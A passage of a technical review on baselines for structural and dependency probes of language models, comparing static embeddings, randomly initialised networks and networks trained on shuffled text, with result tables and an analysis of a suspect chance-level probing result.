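| first *the* – cat | 1 | 8 | −3 | 6 |
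| dog – second *the* | 1 | 4 | +1.5 | 6.5 |
| dog – cat | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 6.5 |

The top four pairs form the spanning tree and are exactly the gold edges. The first *the* and *chased* are also 5.5 apart, but linking them would close a loop. Without the order term, the second *the* would be at distance 5 from both *dog* and *chased*, and one of those wrong edges would replace chased–cat. A probe can thus recover a tree that neither word identity nor word order would give alone, even when no vector combines information from different words.

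Real text gives such a probe a lot of useful information, because a word's relation to its head roughly indicates how far away the head is. In the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues found that 90% of adjectives are within two words of their heads, 90% of determiners within three, and 90% of subjects within seven. For complement clauses, such as *he needs cookies* in *I think he needs cookies*, 90% are within 17 words.

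The baseline fails when a third word determines whether two words are linked. *The* and *dog* have the same vectors in *the dog barked* and *the dog food*, so the probe must predict the same distance between them in both. The true distance is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, where both words depend on *food*. A trained network can adjust the vectors of *the* and *dog* when *food* follows. Even on sentences full of nonsense words, BERT-large's UUAS was 20.4 points higher than the fastText baseline's.

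Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress that none of their baselines encodes any syntax, because none is contextual. This is true if syntax means how the words of a particular sentence fit together, but static vectors contain a good deal of information about part of speech, which is also a grammatical property.

### Labelling an edge and finding one

Static vectors do much better at naming a relation than at finding it. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, in which a small neural classifier receives the relevant words and predicts only a label. For dependencies, the classifier receives the vectors of a word and its correct head. For *atmosphere* and *fun* in *Atmosphere is always fun*, the correct label is "nominal subject". For constituents, it receives all the vectors in a phrase and predicts whether the phrase is a noun phrase, a verb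 phrase or something else.

Each test was run on a model's static embeddings and on its contextual vectors. For CoVe, a translation model, the static embeddings are GloVe vectors, which are derived from how often words occur together. The table gives F1 in percent, with the static score first.

| Model | Part of speech | Dependency label | Constituent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe (static: GloVe) | 85.7 / 94.0 | 75.0 / 83.6 | 56.1 / 81.6 |
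| ELMo | 90.4 / 96.7 | 80.4 / 93.9 | 69.1 / 84.6 |
| GPT | 88.2 / 95.0 | 77.7 / 94.1 | 65.1 / 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 88.4 / 96.7 | 80.1 / 95.1 | 68.4 / 86.7 |
| BERT-large | 88.1 / 96.9 | 80.2 / 95.4 | 69.0 / 87.0 |

ELMo's static vectors achieve 86% of the full model's score on dependency labels. In the structural probe's attachment test, the same vectors (ELMo0) achieve only 35% of ELMo1's UUAS. The two tests use different metrics and data, but these differences are hardly enough to explain the gap.

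Labelling suits static vectors because the experimenter supplies the pair of linked words, and finding that pair is the step that requires context. To attach *the*, a probe must choose among all the other words in the sentence, including several nouns that may look equally suitable. Given the right noun, the label "determiner" follows from the word *the* itself. Repeated words cause no trouble either, because the classifier doesn't have to match each *the* to its noun.

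Supplying the head word matters even for labelling relations. Shen and colleagues' probe received only the dependent word and labelled 41.7% of relations correctly, though it was also a simpler probe and used different vectors and text. A labelling baseline therefore needs the same inputs as the test itself. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (Xu, Gui and colleagues, 2022) does this for 24 languages, taking the difference between head and dependent vectors at layer 0 as well as at later layers.

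The same contrast appears with constituents. In the test by Peters and colleagues, the probe had to find the phrases itself. A linear classifier judged every possible stretch of words, 210 in a 20-word sentence, and a second step assembled the results into a tree. Contextual vectors reached an F1 of nearly 80%, but GloVe reached only 18.1%. These scores are lower than those in the labelling test by about five points for contextual vectors and 38 points for GloVe. The two studies used different corpora and classifiers, but those differences apply to both kinds of vector, so most of GloVe's extra drop probably comes from having to find the phrases.

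The phrase representation also made the task harder. The classifier received only the vectors of a phrase's first and last words, with their product and difference. With static vectors, *the flight to Houston* therefore gives the classifier the same input as *the flight left Houston*, although the first is a noun phrase and the second a clause.

Adding a little local context to static vectors recovers much of the benefit of full context. Tenney and colleagues added a layer that combined each static vector with those of its immediate neighbours. Averaged over all their tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between ELMo's static and contextual scores. Using two neighbours on each side closed 79% of the gap and matched the full model on constituent labels. The full ELMo had the clearest advantage on distant words. Its F1 on dependency labels was only seven points lower for words separated by eight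 tokens than for adjacent words, while the local models' scores dropped quickly with distance.

### Layer 0 in recent decoder models

Static baselines are rare in recent work on decoder models, which predict each word from the ones before it. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) plots UUAS across the layers of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but leaves out the embedding layer. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines static embeddings and finds them rich in information about meaning, but it is not about parse trees.

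Two 2025 studies use layer 0, but not as a competing method. *Derivational Probing* estimates the layer at which each part of a tree emerges in BERT and GPT-2. It averages the layer numbers, weighting each by the UUAS gained since the previous layer, which leaves out the UUAS already reached at layer 0.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) subtracted vectors instead of scores. In 32 models with up to eight billion parameters, they subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its later-layer vectors before training the probe, to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. This removes the original embedding but not necessarily the word's identity, because later layers can add information that also depends on the word. A control probe trained to reproduce distances between GloVe vectors placed each word at nearly the same point in ten different contexts, which suggests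 that much of the information about the word's identity remains.

Layer 0 would be a weak baseline for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They use rotary encoding, so their layer 0 vectors contain no information about word order, and every *the* has the same vector. Comparison with layer 0 can make a model's gain look large. ELMo1, for example, scores 50.2 points above ELMo0 but only 28.1 above the adjacency chain. For models with rotary encoding, the chain or a word-and-position baseline is a fairer test.

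## Networks with random weights

A layer 0 baseline leaves out the effects of the network's later layers. An untrained network includes those layers with random weights, so its score includes whatever a probe can extract from the architecture alone. The amount varies with the architecture. A random recurrent layer turns word order into distance between vectors, while a random BERT mostly passes on the words and positions in its input.

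### Averages that fade with distance

Decay0, the weighted average in the 2019 experiment, is the simplest case. If word k has the static vector e_k, Decay0 gives word i the vector

h_i = Σ_k e_k / 2^|i − k|

Suppose the static vectors are independent, with mean zero and an expected squared length of 1, and take words 5 and 6 of a long sentence. Word 5's static vector has weight 1 in h_5 and 1/2 in h_6, so it adds (1/2)² = 1/4 to their squared distance. Word 6 adds the same. Word 4 has weights of 1/2 and 1/4 and adds 1/16, word 3 adds 1/64, and so on, for a total of 1/12 on each side. The expected squared distance between the neighbours is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.67. For two words d positions apart, it is

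10/3 − 2^(1 − d) × (5/3 + d)

This gives an expected distance of 1.5 at two words and 2.17 at three, rising towards 3.33. Neighbours are the closest pairs, so the expected distances produce the adjacency chain even before a probe is trained. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is 3 in a long sentence, would shrink all the distances equally and leave the tree unchanged.

Real sentences depart from this because words repeat. In *the dog chased the cat*, suppose the four different words have orthogonal unit vectors. The squared distance between the two articles is then 0.32, compared with 0.46 between the first *the* and *dog*, so Kruskal's algorithm still links the articles first. But unlike in ELMo0, the two articles' vectors differ, so training can increase the difference. This helps explain why Decay0 finds so many more edges than ELMo0.

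### Why a random recurrent layer does better

Decay0 weights each word by its distance, regardless of which side it is on. The treebank splits *Boston's flights* into three tokens, *Boston*, *'s* and *flights*, and the gold edges are Boston–'s and Boston–flights. If the two nouns had the same static vector, they would also have the same Decay0 vector, because each has *'s* next to it and a noun two positions away. No probe could then identify which noun *'s* belongs to.

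Proj0's random layer consists of two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Their outputs form separate halves of each word's vector. In the right-to-left half, the vector for *Boston* contains some information about *'s*, but the vector for *flights* does not, because that LSTM processes *flights* before *'s*. Suppose the amount of *'s* shrinks by a factor of two with each step, and the probe keeps only that amount from this half. The values for *Boston*, *'s* and *flights* are then 1/2, 1 and 0. The gold pairs, *Boston*–*'s* and *Boston*–*flights*, each have a squared distance of 1/4, while *'s* and *flights* have a squared distance of 1. The spanning tree is therefore correct, whereas the adjacency chain includes only the first gold pair.

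The halving in Decay0 is realistic for some random LSTMs. At each word, an LSTM multiplies its old memory by a set of numbers between 0 and 1, called the forget gate, and then adds information from the new word. If the weights are small and the biases are zero, the gate values are close to 1/2, so the forward and backward LSTMs are each roughly a one-sided version of Decay0. An LSTM also feeds its last output back through a random matrix, which stores some information about earlier words in different directions of the vector space from the current word's.

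Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested whether these traces survive. They initialised LSTMs with small random weights and zero biases, then trained a classifier to take the vector at one word and name the word a fixed number of positions away. The targets were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Untrained LSTMs did better on this test than every trained one. The first layer was best for immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant words, especially in untrained networks.

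A random LSTM thus records nearby words well, and a probe trained on gold trees can learn which combinations of them usually indicate an edge. This is consistent with the simple departures from the chain of adjacent words that Hewitt and Manning saw in Proj0's trees. These combinations would not give the probe a general way to find a subject ten words before its verb, because the subject's trace has halved ten times by then.

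### Why random attention adds so little

A transformer has no memory that fades along the sentence. Each attention layer gives every word a weighted average of vectors computed from all the words, and a residual connection adds this average to the word's existing vector. The weights come from scores for pairs of words. When the network's weights are small and random, the scores are all close to zero and the attention weights are nearly equal. In the limit, every word receives the same average, m:

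h_i′ = h_i + m, so h_i′ − h_j′ = h_i − h_j

The structural probe uses only differences between vectors, so m cancels. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, but this processes each word separately, so it cannot add information about neighbouring words. The probe is left with the word and position from layer 0, somewhat distorted by the random feed-forward parts.

The table compares expected squared distances under the three kinds of mixing. It assumes independent word vectors with a squared length of 1, a long sentence and no position vectors.

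| Positions apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay0 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| One-sided halving, as in a simplified LSTM | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Equal attention with a residual connection | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A randomly initialized BERT spreads its attention almost equally across the words in a sentence. Its initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 768-dimensional vectors and 64-dimensional attention heads, this gives the attention scores a standard deviation of about 0.3. In a 20-word sentence, most attention weights therefore fall between 3.5% and 7%, compared with 5% for exactly equal attention.

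In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) found that attention in very long sequences is approximately uniform when the scale of the random weights is below a critical value. Above it, each word attends to a few arbitrary others. If word vectors start out at right angles, the critical standard deviation of the attention scores is √(2 ln T) for T words. That is about 2.4 for 20 words, far above BERT's 0.3, although a result for very long sequences is only a rough guide to a single sentence.

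Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, provide a more direct test. They measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens (chance is 0.5). In untrained networks with ordinary attention, where every token sees the whole sequence, nearer tokens did not tend to have more similar vectors, even though the model had position vectors. This is what equal attention predicts for BERT. The evidence is limited because the sequences were short strings of digits and symbols and the measure was cosine similarity, not a tree probe.

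Equal attention would also explain why Wu and colleagues' masking method did so badly on an untrained BERT. Masking a word would have nearly the same effect on every other word, so the effects would contain almost no information about which words belong together.

### Random decoders are different

In a decoder, each word attends only to itself and to earlier words. With equal weights, word k receives the average of the first k word vectors. For independent vectors of squared length 1, the squared distance between the averages at positions k and m, with k before m, is

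1/k − 1/m

The distance from word 3 to word 5 is therefore the distance from 3 to 4 plus the distance from 4 to 5. Distances add up this way along any stretch of the sentence, so the spanning tree of these averages is the chain that links each word to the next. Random attention thus produces word order without position vectors, because neighbouring words average almost the same set of vectors.

Zuo and colleagues found this pattern in untrained six-layer decoders without position vectors. Across four tasks, the similarity score was close to 0.5 for the embeddings and at least 0.97 in every later layer. The scores depended on the standard deviation of the weights. They stayed at 0.97 or higher when it was 0.002 or 0.02, but when it was 0.2 they fell to 0.55 in the first layer and never exceeded 0.73. This agrees with the theory, because with larger weights each word attends to only a few arbitrary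 words, so the averages for two neighbours are no longer nearly the same.

The residual connection also adds each word's own vector, which can hide the pattern in the raw distances, so a random decoder may not reproduce the chain exactly. Still, a random network should be a stronger baseline than layer 0 for Llama, Mistral and other decoders with rotary encoding, because their layer 0 contains no word order. For BERT it may well be weaker, because layer 0 already includes position and the random layers can only distort it.

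### What depth does to a random transformer

If every layer adds a shared vector to every word, the words' vectors become increasingly alike. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) shows that this alignment grows with depth in untrained networks unless the attention and feed-forward outputs are scaled down. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) cites a case where the vectors were almost identical after 12 layers, the depth of BERT-base, and finds that dropout or smaller weights prevent this. Giorlandino and Goldt measured the average cosine similarity of tokens from children's stories in an untrained BERT and found that it closely followed their theory. Strong residual connections kept the similarity below 1.

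A structural probe can still work when vectors are highly similar. Two vectors can be nearly parallel because they share a large component, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The probe can then scale up the small difference that remains. It would have nothing to use only if the vectors were identical, though very small differences could make training harder. The choice of initial weights is therefore part of the baseline, and a paper should report it.

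### Three ways to randomise BERT

Papers use at least three recipes for an untrained BERT, and they remove different things.

- **All weights random.** Every word has an arbitrary vector, so *dog* is no more similar to *cat* than to *the*. Position vectors are also arbitrary, and positions 7 and 8 are no closer than positions 7 and 30. The probe has to learn from gold trees which positions are neighbours and how each word behaves.
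- **Trained embeddings under random layers.** The input vectors retain what training taught them about individual words and positions. Only the layers that combine words are random.
- **Trained embeddings under matched random layers.** The random weights also have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The baseline then keeps the overall scale of the trained weights but not their arrangement.

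The second and third recipes are stricter tests of what the trained layers add, because the gain measured with the first also includes everything learned in the embeddings.

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) used the matched recipe in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They trained structural probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages annotated in Universal Dependencies, and took the random baseline from layer 7. The table gives UUAS in percent and the gain over the random network.

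| Language | Adjacency chain | Random layers | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 23.0 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 26.4 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 22.7 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 27.5 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 21.4 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 20.1 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 28.2 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 21.2 |
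| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 24.1 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 24.1 |
| Average | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 23.9 |

The random network scores higher than the chain in seven languages and lower in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Indonesian. In three of those four, the chain's UUAS is unusually high, at above 52. The random network may also miss some edges between neighbours because its probe learns to fit all the distances in the sentence, not just the shortest ones. On DSpr, which uses all those distances, the random network scores higher than the chain in every language, averaging 0.649 against 0.554. The trained network averages 0.824.

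BERT's gain over the random network ranges only from 20 to 28 points across languages, while its gain over the chain ranges from 16 in Arabic to 41 in German. Part of the apparent difference between languages in how well BERT learned their syntax therefore comes from differences in how often their parse-tree edges join neighbouring words.

Chi and colleagues report that the random baseline performed about equally well at every layer. This would be expected if random layers mainly pass on the embeddings, and it suggests that growing similarity between vectors did little harm. Chi and colleagues left out a layer 0 baseline because Hewitt and Manning had found static vectors to be weak, but that finding was for ELMo0, which has no position information, and it does not carry over to BERT.

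### Random layers compared with layer 0

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) filled this gap. It is mainly about nonsense sentences, but it also compares multilingual BERT with three baselines on ordinary text in five languages. It uses DepProbe, which has two linear maps. One predicts each word's relation to its head, including which word is the root, and the other predicts tree distances between words. DepProbe builds the tree by starting from the most likely root and repeatedly adding the closest remaining word. This gives every edge a direction, so the paper reports UAS.

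| UAS (%) | Trained | Layer 0 | Random layers, trained embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 38.9 |
| English | 74.2 | 45.6 | 41.9 | 37.8 |
| French | 76.0 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| German | 84.4 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 36.1 |

BERT's layer 0 is the strongest baseline in every language. Adding random layers on top of it lowers UAS by 3.3 to 12.3 points. In the 2019 experiment, a random LSTM layer raised the UUAS of ELMo's static vectors by 33 points. The metrics and treebanks differ, but the explanation predicts these opposite effects, because the LSTM supplied word order that its input lacked, while layer 0 already had it.

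Random layers hardly changed the accuracy of relation labels. In English, 65.4% of the labels were correct at layer 0 and 66.4% after random layers, compared with 87.1% in the trained network. Accuracy in the other languages changed by less than a point. Labels depend mainly on word identity, so the random layers seem to preserve word identity better than position, though no test separated the two.

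Making the embeddings random as well lowers the English label score to 58.4%. It also lowers UAS in every language except Arabic, where UAS rises by 7.9 points. (A sentence in the paper's appendix describes the opposite pattern for UAS, which contradicts the scores.) One possible reason for the Arabic result is that word and position vectors are equally large on average in a newly initialized BERT, which could make position easier to extract from random embeddings than from trained ones. It is not obvious why this would matter so much more in Arabic.

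The English gain is 28.6 points over layer 0, 32.3 over random layers with trained embeddings and 36.4 over a fully random network. Reporting only the fully random baseline would therefore make the trained layers look almost eight points more useful than reporting only layer 0. Arps and colleagues did not include a word-order baseline, so it is unclear from their results whether any of these three baselines does better than a directed chain.

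Xu and colleagues found the same ordering with a different measure. They checked whether languages with similar head–dependent difference vectors also had similar grammars, as described by a list of yes-or-no properties. The correlation was 0.80 for layer 7 of the trained network, 0.72 for layer 0 and 0.68 for random layers over trained embeddings. This measure also uses differences between vectors, so anything that random attention adds equally to every word cancels out.

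### How much training data the probe has

A random network contains no knowledge of syntax, so the probe must learn it from its own training data. Zhang and Bowman varied the amount of this data. Their main test was supertagging, in which a classifier assigns each word one of 1,327 detailed grammatical categories that largely determine the sentence's parse. The table gives accuracy in percent. The trained network is their best language model, and the simplest baseline assigns each word its most frequent category.

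| Share of training sentences | Most frequent category | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Gap between LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

The untrained network looks almost as good as the trained one when the classifier is trained on all the data, but it falls below a baseline that ignores context when the classifier gets only 1%. The authors suggest that the classifier memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their categories, which takes many examples. A random network stores those combinations well, as the test on neighbouring words showed. But only the trained network stores similar combinations in similar ways, which lets the classifier generalise from a few hundred sentences.

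The same pattern may not hold for tree probes. Zhang and Bowman used a neural classifier with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can memorise far more than a linear map. In Arps and colleagues' experiments, the German treebank had about 13 times as much training text as the English one, yet the trained network's lead over the fully random one was larger in German (44.8 points against 36.4). The languages differ as well as the amounts of data, so this comparison cannot settle the question, but it suggests that more data alone does not bring a linear tree probe on random vectors close to the trained score.

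Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for memorisation in 17 probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. When they removed the repeated items that had only one label in training, versions of BERT and RoBERTa with random weights lost more accuracy than the trained versions on 11 datasets, including both datasets for labelling dependencies.

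Predicting whether two words share an edge was an exception. In the Penn Treebank version of this task, a classifier could answer 68% of the test items by recalling the same pair of words from training, but removing those items did not hurt random networks more than trained ones. Random networks therefore seem to depend less on repeated word pairs for finding edges than for labeling edges.

Random seeds matter much less than the amount of data. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks scored 85.4% and 85.3% in supertagging with all the data, and 60.9% and 62.0% with 1% of it. For trained multilingual BERT, Arps and colleagues varied the probe's starting values and found standard deviations of at most 0.31 points of UAS on ordinary text. They did not do this for the random networks. The French score fell by only 0.8 points when the embeddings were made random too, so another random network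 might reverse that result. But seeds are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more between trained and random networks.

### What random transformers can represent

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a "polar probe" to recover both tree distances and relation types. The type of a relation corresponds to the direction of the difference between the two linked words' vectors, so the probe succeeds if relations of the same type point in the same direction. In separating pairs of relations of the same type from pairs of different types, it scored 95% on a trained language model and 50%, which is chance, on a randomly initialised one. A low score from one probe does not mean that a random transformer contains nothing useful.

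DepProbe could recover 58.4% of English relation labels from the fully random BERT above because it can learn a label for each common word separately. The polar probe needs one direction shared by all subjects and another shared by all objects. Random embeddings have no such directions, since the vectors for two subjects are unrelated. The polar probe's result is good evidence that its geometry comes from training, but a poor estimate of how much any probe could extract from a random network.

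*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained a transformer's input and output embeddings but left all the layers between them random. These networks learned arithmetic and could tell whether parentheses were balanced, but random LSTMs did not do the same. Balanced parentheses are nested like phrases, so tracking them is closer to parsing than recording nearby words is. According to the paper, the trained embeddings confine the network's activity to a small set of directions in which the random layers happen to perform the required computation.

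Random attention layers can therefore help compute over nested structure if the inputs are chosen to suit them. The baselines for tree probes don't use such inputs. Their embeddings are either random or taken from a network with different, trained layers, and training the probe changes only how trees are decoded from the output. Embeddings trained for the random layers would probably raise the baseline's score, but it would no longer be untrained, because the embeddings would have been learned from text or trees.

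## Networks trained on shuffled text

An untrained network has learned neither which words tend to occur together nor how they are ordered. Training a network on sentences with shuffled words separates the effects of the two. From *cat the chased dog the*, a network can learn that *dog*, *cat* and *chased* occur in the same sentence, but not which animal did the chasing or that *the* comes before its noun. Its improvement over an untrained network measures what co-occurrence contributes, and any further improvement from training on normal text measures what word order in that text contributes.

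Only the training text is shuffled. Researchers probe the network on normal sentences, and its input includes position vectors, so the probe can still use word order.

### Shuffling words and groups of words

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained copies of RoBERTa on different versions of the same 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In the single-word shuffle, every word of a sentence moves to a new position. Each of the other shuffles keeps random stretches of a set length (two, three or four words) intact and shuffles them together with the leftover words. With groups of four, *Book me the flight through Houston* could become *Houston Book me the flight through*. *Book me the flight* stays intact, but *through* and *Houston* are now at opposite ends.

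Another training text also removes co-occurrence, because its words are drawn at random from the whole corpus in proportion to their frequency, with named entities kept whole. A network trained on this resampled text can learn how common each word is, but almost nothing about which words occur together.

The dependency probe came from *Pareto Probing* (2020). It scores every possible head for each word, so its edges have a direction and its metric is unlabeled attachment score (UAS). Sinha and colleagues used a linear version and a neural version with up to five layers, and trained both versions on the English Web Treebank and the Penn Treebank. The table gives UAS in percent, averaged over three copies of each network.

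| Training text | Web, linear | Web, neural | Penn, linear | Penn, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.3 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| Groups of four shuffled | 65.6 | 78.0 | 66.5 | 85.6 |
| Groups of three shuffled | 64.9 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 85.9 |
| Groups of two shuffled | 65.0 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 84.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 56.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 | 79.4 |
| Resampled | 65.7 | 74.2 | 57.3 | 80.1 |

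Shuffling single words lowers the score by 8 to 11 points. Shuffling words in pairs lowers it by only 1 or 2, even though this keeps at most about half of a sentence's neighbouring words together.

Surprisingly, the resampled network scores as high as the single-word shuffle on the Penn Treebank and higher on the web text, although its training text contained no real sentences. Some of the web scores varied by five to seven points between copies of the same network, so the higher scores there may be due to chance. The table gives no evidence that co-occurrence helps a probe find edges. Co-occurrence did help with labelling them on the Penn Treebank, where a linear probe labelled 82.3% of relations correctly after the single-word shuffle, 78.6% after resampling and 88.4% after normal training.

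The table doesn't include an untrained network. Sinha and colleagues tested one only on language-understanding tasks, after training it on each task. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the untrained network scored 65.7%, the resampled network 71.9%, the single-word-shuffle network 82.6% and the normal network 86.1%. Training on shuffled text first thus improved the score by 17 points over the untrained network, compared with 20 points for normal text.

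For trees, the nearest substitute for an untrained RoBERTa is a set of random word vectors in *Pareto Probing*. That paper summarises a probe's accuracy across all levels of complexity in one number, the hypervolume. On English dependency parsing, it was 0.39 for random vectors, 0.40 for fastText and 0.54 for RoBERTa. On the same treebank, Sinha and colleagues report 0.53 for their normal network, 0.49 for the single-word shuffle and 0.51 for the resampled text. If the two papers computed the measure in the same way, both networks trained on scrambled text are much closer to the normal one than to random vectors. But random word vectors contain no position information, so an untrained RoBERTa might well have scored higher than 0.39.

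### A better parser hides the difference

Sinha and colleagues also fed the networks' vectors to a full dependency parser, and the differences almost disappeared. UAS on the web text was 90.9% with the normal network, 91.2% with the single-word shuffle and 90.5% with the resampled one. The parser has recurrent layers of its own and compresses each vector to 100 numbers, so it probably learned most of the syntax from the treebank.

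The network trained on shuffled pairs scored within about two points of the normal one when a probe recovered trees, but about 30 points lower on a test of verb agreement that used no probe. The researchers masked a verb and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to the form that agrees with the subject. The sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in *The flights to the city leave at noon*. The normal network chose correctly in 91.2% of cases, the network trained on shuffled pairs in 61.3% and the network trained on shuffled single words in 59.0%, where guessing would score 50%. A second set of sentences also showed a clear gap. A third showed almost none, but scores on it varied by more than ten points between copies of the same network.

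The agreement results suggest that a dependency probe can score well on a network that makes little use of syntax in its own predictions. Sinha and colleagues drew a similar lesson about probes with trained parameters and argued that co-occurrence statistics explain most of the benefit of pre-training. Later papers, including *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), still cite the work as a sign of robustness to disrupted word order.

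### How word order survives the shuffle

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that some of the word order survived shuffling, contrary to what that reading assumes.

The largest leak of word order comes from subwords. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step. If *treebank* is split into *tree* and *bank*, the pieces stay adjacent and in order wherever the word lands. The piece in the previous position is then a good predictor of a masked *bank*, so the network can predict better by learning which position vectors belong to neighbouring positions. Abdou and colleagues trained some small networks on text shuffled before splitting and others on text shuffled after it. Both groups developed patterns in their position vectors, but only shuffling before splitting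 produced bands like those in the full-sized networks.

Chance also leaves some neighbours together. In a random shuffle of n words, each pair of adjacent positions has a 1/n chance of holding two words that were originally neighbours in that order. This is only 5% in a 20-word sentence but 20% in a five-word one. (Forbidding words from staying in place changes these figures slightly.)

Sentence length is a subtler clue, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words. *Thank*, for example, often occurs in the short sentence *Thank you*, so it is usually near a sentence boundary even after shuffling. To isolate this effect, Abdou and colleagues trained two small networks on random words. The position vectors showed no pattern when all the words came from one distribution, but a pattern appeared when short sentences contained words mostly from one half of the vocabulary and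 long sentences mostly from the other.

Another possible leak in the original experiment was that Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, which could give all sentences of the same length the same scrambled order. A network might then learn that order as if it were a regular language. They trained another network with varied seeds, and its scores on most language-understanding tasks barely changed, but they did not repeat the dependency probes.

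Simple linear classifiers can recover word order from the single-word-shuffle network. Given the final-layer vectors of two words from a normal sentence, a classifier trained on 10,000 examples identified which came first with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the normal network and 50.2%, or chance, for one trained without position vectors. A regression on the vector of a single word explained 60% of the variation in its position, compared with 68% for the normal network and 3% for the one without position vectors. Some of this word-order information may come simply from having position vectors in the input, since Abdou and colleagues did not test an untrained network that had them. A tree probe can use the information whatever its source.

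They also tested a dependency probe separately on edges of different lengths. The shuffled network came closest to the normal one on edges between neighbouring words. This is the expected result if the shuffled network's trees depend heavily on local word order, and it means the normal network's lead understates what word order contributes.

### A structural probe that scores no better than chance

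In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues reported training structural probes on the single-word-shuffle network, released as RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1. They trained 13 probes, one on the embeddings and one on the output of each of the 12 layers. On the development section of the Penn Treebank, the best probe had a UUAS of 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base, and the worst had 8.4%. They concluded that the network does not recover dependency trees at any depth.

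The scores were close to those of random trees, which get just under 10% on this section. The probe was also almost equally accurate on short and long edges, as it would be if every pair of words were equally likely to be linked.

Such a low score is hard to reconcile with the other baselines. ELMo's static vectors reached 26.8% on the test section of the same treebank without any information about word order. RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1's embeddings contain both word vectors and position vectors, so even the first of the 13 probes had more information than that. The adjacency chain gets 49% on the development section, and a structural probe can reproduce the chain from position vectors alone if they encode which positions are neighbours.

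This result also conflicts with earlier work on the same kind of network. Sinha and colleagues' linear probe reached a UAS of 57.2% on the Penn Treebank. UAS and UUAS are different metrics, but a tree's UAS sets a lower limit on its UUAS. In a 20-word sentence, a tree with 57% of its heads correct has at least ten correct edges out of 19, even if one of the correct heads is the root. The structural probe found fewer than two. Sinha and colleagues' probe has more freedom than a structural probe, because it can score a pair differently depending on which word is the head, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. The structural probe does well on normally trained networks.

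The flat accuracy across edge lengths is just as odd, given what Abdou and colleagues found. A regression that explains 60% of the variation in position misplaces words by several positions, so it can't identify exact neighbours, but it should still make nearby words more likely to be linked than distant ones.

The released networks seem to work. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested them on word analogies and found only slight differences between the shuffled networks and the normal one. The more likely explanation is a fault in how Vigneaux and colleagues extracted the vectors, matched them to words or trained the probes.

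A failure to load the trained weights would not explain the chance score, because it would leave a random network, and probes on random networks recover far more than 9% of edges. The method for matching vectors to treebank words worked for GPT-2, which splits text in the same way as RoBERTa and scored 77.6%. However, a mistake specific to this model could still have attached vectors to the wrong words within each sentence, which would destroy both word identity and word order.

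Another possible explanation is that the probes failed to train. If a probe's matrix had stayed close to its random starting values, its trees would roughly follow the raw distances between vectors. Trees built from those distances tend to link repeated or similar words, such as two occurrences of *the*, which could explain why the scores are slightly below chance. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in the network, but an unlucky start could not plausibly explain 13 failures in a row. The cause would have to be something the probes shared, such as a learning rate that did not suit these vectors.

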